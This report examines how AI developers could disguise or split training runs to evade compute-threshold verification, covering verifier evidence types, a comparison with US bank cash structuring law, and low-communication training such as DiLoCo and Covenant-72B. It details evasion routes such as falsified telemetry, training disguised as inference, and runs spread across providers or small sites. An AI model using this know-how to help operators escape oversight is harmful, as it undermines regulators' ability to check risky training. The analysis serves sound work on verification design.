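# How a data-center operator could disguise AI training from hardware-based verification, and what disguise costs

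## What does the verifier look at, and what does the operator control?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation (a single addition or multiplication). Lawmakers use training compute as a rough stand-in for how capable, and so how risky, the model may be. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or a size of chip cluster, above which the developer must report the training run, assess its risks, or not do it.

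*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three practical reasons why compute appeals to regulators: large training runs need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and FLOP can be counted. But someone has to check the count. The operator, called the "prover" in some papers, runs the data center and its software. The verifier, perhaps a regulator or a rival state, checks the operator's claims. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for such checks, assumes a "covert adversary", an operator that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can keep looking compliant. To break the rule, such an operator has to disguise its training, which takes resources.

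### One training step

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that determine its behavior. Training changes the weights, while inference runs the model with its weights fixed to produce outputs.

Training consists of thousands or millions of steps. In the forward pass of each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and measure the error in the predictions. In the backward pass, called backpropagation, they work back from that error layer by layer to compute the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. A large run splits each batch across many groups of chips. Each group computes a gradient from its share of the text, and the groups then exchange and average their gradients. Finally, the optimizer step applies the averaged gradient to the weights,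 and the next batch begins.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it leaves different physical traces from training. The gradient of a model with 70 billion weights has 70 billion entries, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and in ordinary training the groups exchange that much data at every step. A thousand-word answer fits in a few kilobytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this gap by letting, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves while capping their outside connection at a rate that can carry text but not gradients. Training also fills memory differently, since the chips must keep intermediate results for the backward pass and usually some running averages for each weight. In a synchronized run, thousands of chips compute together and then wait together, so the cluster's power draw rises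 and falls with the steps.

None of these traces is inevitable. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips work alone for many steps between synchronizations, reduces the traffic. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, adds a lot of inference to a training run.

The standard estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass contains two calculations of about that size, one for the gradient of the weights and one to carry the error back to the layer below, which makes 4 more. (Inference therefore costs about 2N per token.) The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and for a model that uses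 only part of its weights on each token, N means the part in use.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar figure, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

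The calculation is easy once the verifier has N and D, but both numbers come from the operator. The verifier can make a second estimate without them by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed actually used, and the duration. An Nvidia H100, the reference chip in policy papers, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second in the common 16-bit format. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of peak for 90 days can do about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate doesn't rely on the operator's account of its model, but it doesn't show what the chips were doing.

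### The rules at stake

The EU's compute threshold is backed by the most extensive legal obligations and enforcement powers. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The threshold may change, because the Commission can amend it without new legislation. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*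 that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. It became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and its deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents are 15 days and 24 hours, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the same 10^26 threshold for models (*Keep the Future Human*, 2023). According to Ansari, the order also covered cloud providers that hosted clusters with fast networking and a speed above 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed at peak. The White House revoked the order in January 2025.

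The strictest limits have been proposed but not adopted. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence research halted, drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of chips in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside such a facility, would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP, or five years at a more realistic 40% of peak. The draft defines a training run broadly enough to include learning methods that use no gradients, so an operator that gave up backpropagation would still be bound by the rule, whether or not it could be detected.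 The draft's backers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

The lower the compute threshold, the more complete the verifier's evidence has to be. In 90 days, the cluster of 10,000 H100s described earlier could not complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 would take up a third of the cluster's work, which would be hard to hide. A run of 10^24 would take up about 3%, so to rule it out the verifier would have to account for about 97% of everything the chips did. Nobody does this today. The arrangements in Europe, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking them in any of the three.

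### Declared work and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, starts from declarations, which are the operator's own records of which jobs ran on which chips and when, supplied in a form that protects trade secrets. The verifier must then establish that the declared work complies with the rules and that there is no large undeclared work.

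For declared work, the verifier first checks that the record is accurate, meaning that the chips produced these models and outputs in the way it describes. The verifier then checks that the work has the properties the rule requires. For undeclared work, the verifier checks first that the known data centers have no unexplained activity, and then that the operator has no hidden data centers or scattered stocks of chips.

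Different evasions undermine different parts of this scheme. An operator who passes off training as something else makes the record inaccurate. One who trains in the gaps between declared jobs makes the accounting of known data centers incomplete. Compute structuring, which means splitting or altering jobs so that none triggers a rule, is harder to deal with because each declaration may be true. The violation appears only when the jobs are added together, and to find it, the verifier has to know which jobs belong to the same model.

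A sensible cheater would target the weakest check, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole regime as about as strong as its worst-covered part. They also note that small violations in several categories can add up to a large one. To allow for this, they propose a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the limit that matters.

Compute accounting completes the case that no forbidden run took place. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, the operator keeps a register of chip activity, the verifier tests the register, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. They call that last step "non-trivial" for most ways of classifying chip activity, and the 3% figure above gives some idea why.

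Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover the whole problem alone. Three use hardware: security features inside the AI chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human layers are closer to ready, and they can expose a training run that the operator has disguised from the hardware, because the engineers who worked on it know about it. Their strength depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

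### The evidence

Declarations take little effort to make and can be very detailed, down to training data, code and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). They are evidence only if the verifier can test them, chiefly by re-execution, which means repeating a random sample of the declared work on a trusted computer to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake records that pass this test, so re-execution needs further checks.

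Telemetry means readings of a chip's physical activity. Cloud companies already collect much of it for billing, including chip-hours, power draw and network use. According to Ansari, the H100 has built-in counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Software trained on such readings has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only under cooperative conditions. Ansari found no systematic test against users trying to disguise their workloads. A more basic weakness is that the counters were designed for debugging, and whoever controls the firmware interface can access them.

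Attestation is meant to fix that weakness. The chip uses a secret key to sign statements about its identity, its software or its work. The signature is useful only if the chip also has secure boot, which lets it start only with approved system software. Shavit's proposal, in which firmware occasionally saves a copy of the weights in a chip's memory, also depends on secure boot. Experts disagree about how soon such functions could be good enough for use between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

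Network taps sit outside the chips and copy or fingerprint a sample of the data that passes between racks, between servers, or possibly between individual chips. This data is rich evidence because it includes the exchanges that training depends on. However, a tap between racks doesn't record what happens inside a rack, and the strongest taps need redesigned hardware right next to the chip.

Outside meters for power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions provide much less information. Baker and colleagues would use them to look for declared jobs that run slower than they should, power use beyond what those jobs need, and physical patterns that do not match the declared work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says a sealed power or bandwidth meter can authenticate only its own measurement, not anything about the computation inside. High power use over a long period could come from a climate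 simulation as well as from AI training. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate (the share of compliant activity that a detector wrongly flags) for detecting training from power use, so it is hard to say how much weight an alarm deserves.

Chip registries record who owns which chips and where they are, but not how the chips are used. The verifier uses the registry's total to check whether an operator has accounted for all its chips. If an operator can own 12,000 chips and admit to 10,000, even perfect evidence about those 10,000 is of little help. A registry is plausible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. But Shavit points out that by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to locate.

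### Three evaders

How far to trust any of this depends on what the evader can reach.

The weakest evader is a cloud tenant, a customer who rents chips in someone else's data center. The tenant chooses only which jobs to run. The cloud company owns the logs, the meters and the building, so the tenant cannot edit the records if the company is honest. But the tenant can spread work across several accounts or companies so that none has a complete record of it.

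The next operator has full control of the software but does not open the machines. It writes the job scheduler, keeps the logs, and can alter any reading that passes through its own programs on the way to the verifier. Most of the interesting cases involve this kind of operator, because a large AI company normally has this control in its own data center.

The third evader also tampers with hardware. It may extract a chip's secret key, run a cable around a tap, or interfere with a meter. It may also have a state's resources. Scher and Thiergart treat well-resourced states as the main threat.

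Evidence can fail against any of these in two ways. The evader can falsify a reading, so that the meter's record no longer matches what happened. Or the evader can leave the reading true and change the work, so that an honest record of training looks like a record of something permitted. Good seals and signatures help with falsified readings and do nothing whatever about disguised work. Judging only by resistance to falsification, and going by how each device works, the position is roughly this:

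| Evidence | Cloud tenant | Operator controlling the software | Operator also tampering with hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations alone | Provider can compare them with its own records | Fails | Fails |
| Declarations with re-execution | Holds for the sampled work | Holds unless the operator can fake matching records | Same, if the trusted computer is out of reach |
| Chip telemetry | Holds | Fails unless protected firmware signs it | Fails once the operator can forge signatures |
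| Attestation | Holds | Holds if secure boot and the secret key do | Doubtful without inspections |
| Network taps | Holds | Holds for the cables they cover | Needs seals and a check for extra cables |
| Outside meters | Holds | Holds | Needs seals and inspections |
| Chip registries | Holds, but shows nothing about use | Holds if inspectors count the chips | Needs checks on chip identity |

These are judgements about designs, many of which nobody has built. Baker and colleagues expect the hardware layers to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure progress substantially.

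The last column is less bleak if the standard is tamper evidence. Ansari argues that this is the right standard, as in nuclear inspections, where a broken seal is itself a finding, and that nobody should wait for a device no state could break. Tamper evidence works well against Shavit's covert adversary, an operator that must keep looking compliant and so can't leave broken seals. It works poorly if the operator can tamper without leaving a mark, or if it needs only a few weeks' head start and no longer minds being caught.

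How much an evader knows about the verifier's detector is separate from how much it controls. A white-box evader knows exactly how the detector works and can test a disguise against a copy of it beforehand. Any of the three, including the tenant, might be in that position. A detection rate measured on people who were not trying to hide is weak evidence of how well the detector would work against them.

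### What evasion costs

A disguise that works may still not be worth using, so this report measures its cost in two ways. Throughput cost is the extra time the disguise adds per unit of training data. If a cluster normally processes a batch in 10 seconds and takes 15 under disguise, the throughput cost is 50%. Learning cost is the extra training compute the disguised run needs to reach the same quality. A method that makes the gradient slightly less accurate may process data at full speed but need 20% more of it.

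The two penalties multiply, so a run with both needs 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times the chip-hours. The operator can let a 90-day run on 10,000 chips take 162 days, or keep to 90 days by using 18,000 chips. At $30,000 for an H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, the 8,000 extra chips cost $240 million before servers, cables and electricity. That figure assumes the work spreads perfectly over the larger cluster, which it seldom does. Some disguises also need extra equipment, such as memory, regardless of how much they slow the run.

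Disguise that only lowers throughput doesn't change the run's FLOP count, but it makes the run take longer, which gives inspectors more days to find it. If the disguise instead reduces how much the model learns from each token, the operator needs more training tokens (D). That raises total compute (C = 6ND), so the operator has a bigger run to hide.

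## What happened when bank customers split deposits to avoid reporting?

The word "structuring" comes from American banking law. US banks have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s, and some customers have split their cash into smaller amounts to avoid the reports. The Treasury, Congress and the Supreme Court have all responded, so there is a long record of how people behave around a fixed reporting threshold.

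### Adding up a day's cash

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The report names the person who made the transaction and the person it was for. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that banks and other institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 through 2023. If the threshold had kept pace with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

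Someone with $18,000 can try to avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000. In 1987 the Treasury responded by requiring banks to add such transactions together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank treats several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Weekend deposits count toward the next business day. The current rule, *Aggregation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, also requires the bank to combine transactions from all its domestic branches. The bank must therefore report two $9,000 deposits made at different branches on the same Tuesday if it knows they belong to the same person.

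The rule doesn't cover deposits on different days or at different banks. Sometimes it is also unclear who counts as the same person. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, ruled in *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* that a bank need not combine the cash transactions of separately incorporated businesses merely because one person owns them. Whether the bank must combine them depends on the facts of each case.

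Banks have found it hard to apply the rule on adding up a customer's cash transactions in a day. One large bank told GAO that it records the identity of anyone handling $500 or more in cash, in case later transactions that day take the total over the threshold. Three other large banks interpreted the same rules as not requiring them to record identities for transactions below $10,000. Combining too many transactions also causes problems. One bank described reports that named more than 750 parties, and some investigators complained that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to follow.

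### Ratzlaf and the question of intent

Congress also made structuring itself a crime. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to anyone who splits transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, even if the customer earned the money honestly and owes no tax on it.

In the leading case, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack in October 1988 at a casino in Reno, Nevada, which gave him a week to pay. According to Pomeroy-Murphy's case brief, *Ratzlaf v. United States*, he came back with $100,000 in cash, and a casino employee told him that casinos and banks both had to report cash dealings above $10,000. Ratzlaf then went from one local bank to another buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, so a bank that sold him only one check had no other purchase to count toward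 the reporting threshold.

Ratzlaf plainly knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but the criminal penalty at the time applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. According to the Justice Department's guide for prosecutors, *2033. Structuring*, federal appeals courts had consistently held that prosecutors did not need to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal, until one court ruled otherwise in 1993. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled for Ratzlaf by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the government had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

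Congress reversed the effect of the decision later that year by giving section 5324 its own penalty clause, which doesn't contain the word "willfully". Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant meant to evade the reports, but no longer that he knew this was a crime. According to FindLaw's copy of the section, the maximum sentence is five years, or ten if the defendant was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

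### Reports below the threshold

In 1992 Congress authorized the Treasury to require suspicious-activity reports, which banks file when they suspect a crime. A series of deposits just under $10,000 is a standard reason to file one, even if the deposits are made on different days. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, these reports also have thresholds, usually $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect.

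GAO found that financial institutions flagged more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, or roughly one for every 20 currency reports. Law enforcement agencies accessed structuring reports through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year, but accessed only 5.4% of the currency reports filed over the decade.

Most of the law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed stressed that criminals know about the reporting threshold and change their behavior to stay below it. Many officials thought this made the criminals easier to catch by other means. If they are right, currency reports are useful even when nobody reads them, because avoiding them requires conduct that a bank can notice. This argument is plausible, but it rests on the officials' experience. Nobody knows how many structured deposits the banks miss, so the 900,000 flags can't be turned into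 a detection rate.

The value of the whole system is also in dispute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting rules, counts 27.5 million reports in 2024, of which 20.5 million recorded only a large cash transaction, and puts the banks' compliance costs at $59 billion. The IRS, the federal tax agency, cites a 98% conviction rate in its criminal cases that used bank reports. That rate is weak evidence of what the reports contributed, since IRS investigators use them in nearly all their cases. GAO found that only about 35 IRS criminal cases a year started from a currency report.

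### Seizures from people with legal money

Structuring is a crime regardless of where the money came from, so the government could seize structured cash that its owner had earned legally. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reviewed these seizures and found that the IRS had enforced structuring laws mainly against legally obtained money (*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, 2017).

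TIGTA randomly sampled 278 forfeiture cases based mainly on structuring. In 91% of them, the owners had obtained the money legally, according to Bangor Daily News' *The IRS took millions from innocent people* (2017), and many owners ran restaurants, gas stations or jewelry stores. In 231 cases (83%), the money was legal and TIGTA identified no tax violation either. The IRS had seized about $17 million in those cases, ABA Banking Journal reported in *Watchdog* (2017).

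In 54 cases, owners gave reasonable explanations for keeping their transactions under $10,000, but in most of those cases TIGTA found no sign that investigators had looked into the explanations, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. One reason was that the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", seizures the government could settle quickly. In October 2014 the IRS changed its policy to pursue structuring only where the money came from an illegal source, but ABA Banking Journal notes that TIGTA found some mishandled cases after that date.

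TIGTA sampled cases in which the government had already acted, so these percentages don't show what share of ordinary customers the banks wrongly flag. Some of the owners may also have split their deposits to avoid reporting, which is illegal even with legally earned money. But in most of the sampled cases, the government had taken money from people with no apparent connection to the crimes the reports are meant to uncover.

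### The threshold in 2026

The threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, although pressure to raise it had grown. In January a House committee voted 30–24 for a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). A Senate bill, the *STREAMLINE Act*, would raise it to the same figure. According to PYMNTS, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that his department was working on higher thresholds that would also take into account how long a bank had known its customer.

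In parts of Texas and New Mexico, the Treasury has instead lowered the reporting threshold for currency exchanges, check cashers and similar businesses. They must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. FinCEN evidently expects structuring at the lower threshold too, because it encourages these businesses to report customers who seem to be splitting their cash to stay below $1,000.

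### Does the comparison with compute hold?

A compute threshold gives an operator the same reason to split its work. A regulator can adapt the banking remedies by adding related jobs together, prohibiting deliberate splitting, and looking for suspicious patterns among small jobs, but each remedy works differently for compute.

The adding-up rule's one-day window suits cash because a deposit takes minutes, but it would be useless for training, which can take months. The cluster of 10,000 H100s from the previous section performs about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. It would never trigger a report under a threshold of 10^24 FLOP per day, even though its 90-day total is about 31 times that amount. So the verifier has to add up computation over the life of a model, across however many jobs that involves. It also has to add by model rather than by customer, because a big cloud customer may exceed any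 threshold by running thousands of unrelated jobs, and the total would reveal little about any one model.

Under an intent rule, a developer's purpose would probably be harder to prove than its knowledge of the law, which was the difficulty in Ratzlaf. A company that trains large models has lawyers and could seldom claim not to know the law. But developers stop and restart runs because machines fail, and they divide work among buildings because no single building has enough power, so an honest operator's jobs may also look split. The best evidence of a bad purpose would be internal messages and staff testimony, which a domestic prosecutor can demand and a rival state usually can't. A treaty would be safer if it limited the total across split jobs, whatever the reason for the splitting.

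Pattern detection depends on someone who sees the transactions and has a duty to report them. In banking this is the bank, which stands between the customer and the government and faces penalties of its own. A cloud company could monitor and report on its tenants in the same way. But an AI company that trains in its own data center is, in effect, both the depositor and the bank, so it would have to file suspicious-activity reports on itself.

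A verifier would have far fewer parties to watch than a bank regulator does. Nearly 11 million business customers appeared in currency reports in fiscal 2023 alone, while few organizations own or rent out enough chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The verifier could therefore investigate every suspicious pattern before anyone imposed a penalty, which the IRS failed to do. This advantage shrinks as the threshold falls. A rule that covered clusters as small as 16 chips, like the draft treaty described earlier, would apply to far more owners, and the number of false alarms would start to approach the banks'.

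A longer run also gives inspectors more chances to detect it. Suppose a weekly check has a 10% chance of detecting a disguised run. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of 13 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^13, or about 75%. Real checks would do worse, because a disguise that works one week will often work the next.

Reporting thresholds also become outdated differently for cash and compute. Inflation has made $10,000 a smaller sum, so banks report more and more ordinary business. Cheaper chips similarly bring more developers above a fixed FLOP threshold, but better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Raising the threshold would spare ordinary developers but let more of the capable models go unreported, a tradeoff the Treasury doesn't face with cash.

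The biggest difference between splitting deposits and splitting a training run is that the parts of a training run must be combined to produce one strong model. Ratzlaf could hand the casino his checks one by one, each worth its face value, and splitting the money took him little more than an afternoon and some bank fees. An operator that splits a training run into ten unconnected runs gets ten weaker models. To combine the work, it has to either pass a checkpoint from each job to the next or have the jobs exchange model updates as they run. These transfers leave a kind of evidence that structured deposits never do, though a checkpoint can also travel as an ordinary-looking file. Combining the work can also slow training and reduce model quality, by an amount that depends largely on how often the separate jobs have to synchronize.

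## Can one training run be split so that every part stays below the threshold?

An operator can split a training run by time, by company or by place. In a sequential split, one job trains the model and saves a checkpoint, and the next job continues from it. In a split across cloud providers, jobs at several companies each train a copy of the model at the same time and periodically merge their changes. In a split across small sites, the operator spreads its own chips over many buildings, each small enough to escape registration.

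Splitting a forbidden run doesn't make it legal, because the EU's threshold counts the cumulative compute behind a model, and the draft treaty described earlier covers chips that work together over a network. The operator still benefits, because no outsider has a record of the whole run. Honest developers also split runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that Google trained Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers.

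### How cloud providers could link the jobs

The sequential split reduces training efficiency the least. It changes the logistics but almost none of the computation, so throughput barely falls and the model learns as much from each token as before. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes a method cloud companies could use to detect both sequential splits and splits across providers.

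The method relies mostly on usage records that cloud companies already keep: how many machines a customer ordered, of what type and for how long, their energy use, the traffic between them, and the data entering and leaving. Some companies also record how busy each chip and its memory are. None of this involves looking at the customer's code, training data or model. Seferis and Fist would also require companies to check who their customers are and to report large jobs, under coded identifiers, to each other or to a regulator. They expect that fewer than ten companies could host a frontier run.

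The host first sorts jobs, recording any that the customer declares as training. For every other job, it compares the total operations, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines with a limit for each. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. The host excludes only jobs below all three. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for a single job, so that the host still flags a piece as small as a hundredth of a forbidden run.

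The method then links each customer's marked jobs. It goes through every time window between the start of the customer's earliest job and the end of its latest. Within each window, it adds up the computation of marked jobs that ran one after another, of those that ran side by side and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and of combinations of the two. If a total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed exceeds the speed limit, an inspector takes a closer look. Suppose a customer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 20 jobs of 5 × 10^24. Each job is five times the single-job limit, so the host marks all 20, and together they reach the legal threshold.

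The speed limit addresses an operator willing to train slowly. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they treat a run that takes three years or more as "effectively safe" because the field will have advanced by then. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, the limit is about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which is roughly what 2,700 H100s deliver at 40% of peak.

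Linking jobs this way doesn't check whether one job's checkpoint went into the next. Without records of checkpoint lineage, a company that trains ten unrelated models in a row looks the same as one that trains a single model in ten pieces. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms because they consider missing a dangerous run worse than an unnecessary inspection. False alarms would be far more common at the draft treaty's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because the same hundredfold margin would put the single-job limit at 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s running at 40% of peak reach in 18 days.

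Seferis and Fist reason through the scenarios rather than testing any of this on real jobs, partly because public records of cloud jobs contain nothing representative of frontier training. The method's detection and false-alarm rates are therefore still unknown.

Their reasoning is most convincing for sequential splits, since adding the pieces together cancels the effect of dividing them. They also argue that a customer who disguises training as inference or a climate simulation can add fake activity but can't reduce the computation, speed or bandwidth that training needs. They are right about computation. Low-communication training shows that the bandwidth can be reduced, but a big enough job still exceeds the limit on total operations. The method therefore deals with disguise by flagging almost every large job, including big inference services, and leaves inspectors to find out which ones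 are training.

Parallel jobs are harder to link, because the method can connect them only through the data they exchange. Seferis and Fist say the method would fail if jobs could train almost independently and combine their results at the end. Researchers have tried this on a small scale with mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many specialized parts. The problem would be worse if the separate jobs could also be small. Better training methods are a milder problem. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the limits, but the method would still work.

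### Who classifies the jobs?

The later totals count only the jobs that the host marks, so a host can keep a training job out of every total by labeling it as something else. An honest cloud company could mislabel a job that its customer had disguised well, depending on how good workload classifiers are. A dishonest company could mislabel jobs on purpose, and an AI company with its own data centers would again be reporting on itself.

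Splitting a run across companies also makes it harder to detect. If ten providers each host a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run, each records a job of only 10^25 FLOP, and somebody has to combine the ten records under one customer's name. Seferis and Fist think this is technically easy, since the providers already hold the data, but politically hard, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. Kryś and colleagues also expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information, and in 2025 they judged that work on identity checks and job monitoring was moving too slowly. Because the method adds up compute by customer, somebody also has to discover when ten customers have one owner, much as banks do with separately incorporated businesses.

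Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears about decentralized training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply a frontier run, even one spread over several locations, and a government could track those companies' chip purchases. The article adds that linking many small facilities would require huge amounts of fiber-optic cable, and therefore visible construction. The ownership argument still holds for the very largest runs, but the cable argument looks weaker now that developers have trained a fairly large model over ordinary internet connections.

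### Training with little communication

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years if gradients were exchanged at every step over a typical home connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, removes most of the traffic. Every group of chips starts a round with the same weights, θ_old, and trains its own copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. Group m ends up with the weights θ_m. The M groups then average their changes:

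Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

A second optimizer uses Δ in place of a gradient to update θ_old. All the groups receive the merged weights and begin the next round. They communicate H times less often than in ordinary training.

Updates become less accurate when groups train separate copies of the model and then average their changes. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains, the copies drift further apart the longer they train alone, so the average is less like the step that synchronized training would have taken. Using more groups also makes the update less accurate. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, reads the published experiments as showing that using eight groups hurts learning as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. An operator that splits a run across eight providers would therefore need about 50% more compute to make up for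 the loss.

Newer versions have reduced some of these drawbacks. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team trained models of up to 9 billion weights using eight groups that never waited for each other, and the models scored about as well on benchmarks as centrally trained ones. This may be consistent with Epoch AI's figure, since a 1.5-fold difference in compute changes benchmark scores only slightly. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts how often the groups synchronize, which cut the data they sent by about a quarter when fine-tuning a model of 8 billion weights. However, the model still scored 4.25 points lower than one given standard training on a test of following instructions.

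Covenant-72B is the largest published run of this kind that Rahman (2026) could find for *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Up to 20 sites at a time trained the model, which has 72 billion weights, on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). By the formula C = 6ND, that is about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the draft treaty's limit. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, so communication reduced throughput by only about 6%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained centrally on nearly twice as many tokens. The comparison is rough because Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests and the two models differ in their data and training recipes. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* similarly says that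 people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

Covenant-72B weakens the case that Seferis and Fist make against parallel splits. They argued that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a flow of data too large to miss, but they were discussing experiments with four servers and models of up to a billion weights. At four bytes per weight, a full update for Covenant-72B would take 288 gigabytes. The project compressed each update 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes, and sent one only about every 20 minutes. That is a reduction of more than 4,000-fold compared with sending the full gradient at every step, and a 2-gigabyte transfer is ordinary for a cloud customer.

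Seferis and Fist also expected the exchanges to come at regular, recognizable intervals. Kryś and colleagues doubt that a verifier could count on this, because developers can probably mask the pattern. Newer training methods also make the pattern less regular. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges the weights piece by piece instead of in a burst, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) removes the moment at which all copies agree exactly. But the jobs still have to exchange data with each other for months, which could reveal them if providers compared their records. The Covenant-72B run provides a lot of evidence about whether such training works, but very little about whether it can stay secret, because the people behind it weren't hiding anything.

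### What it costs to use small sites

An operator that owns its chips and keeps every site below the registration limit has no cloud company watching it. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to estimate the cost of splitting a training run across such sites. Rahman assumed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site, an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connection, and up to two years of training.

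The simulator starts from the operations the chips perform, C_raw, and reduces them in two stages:

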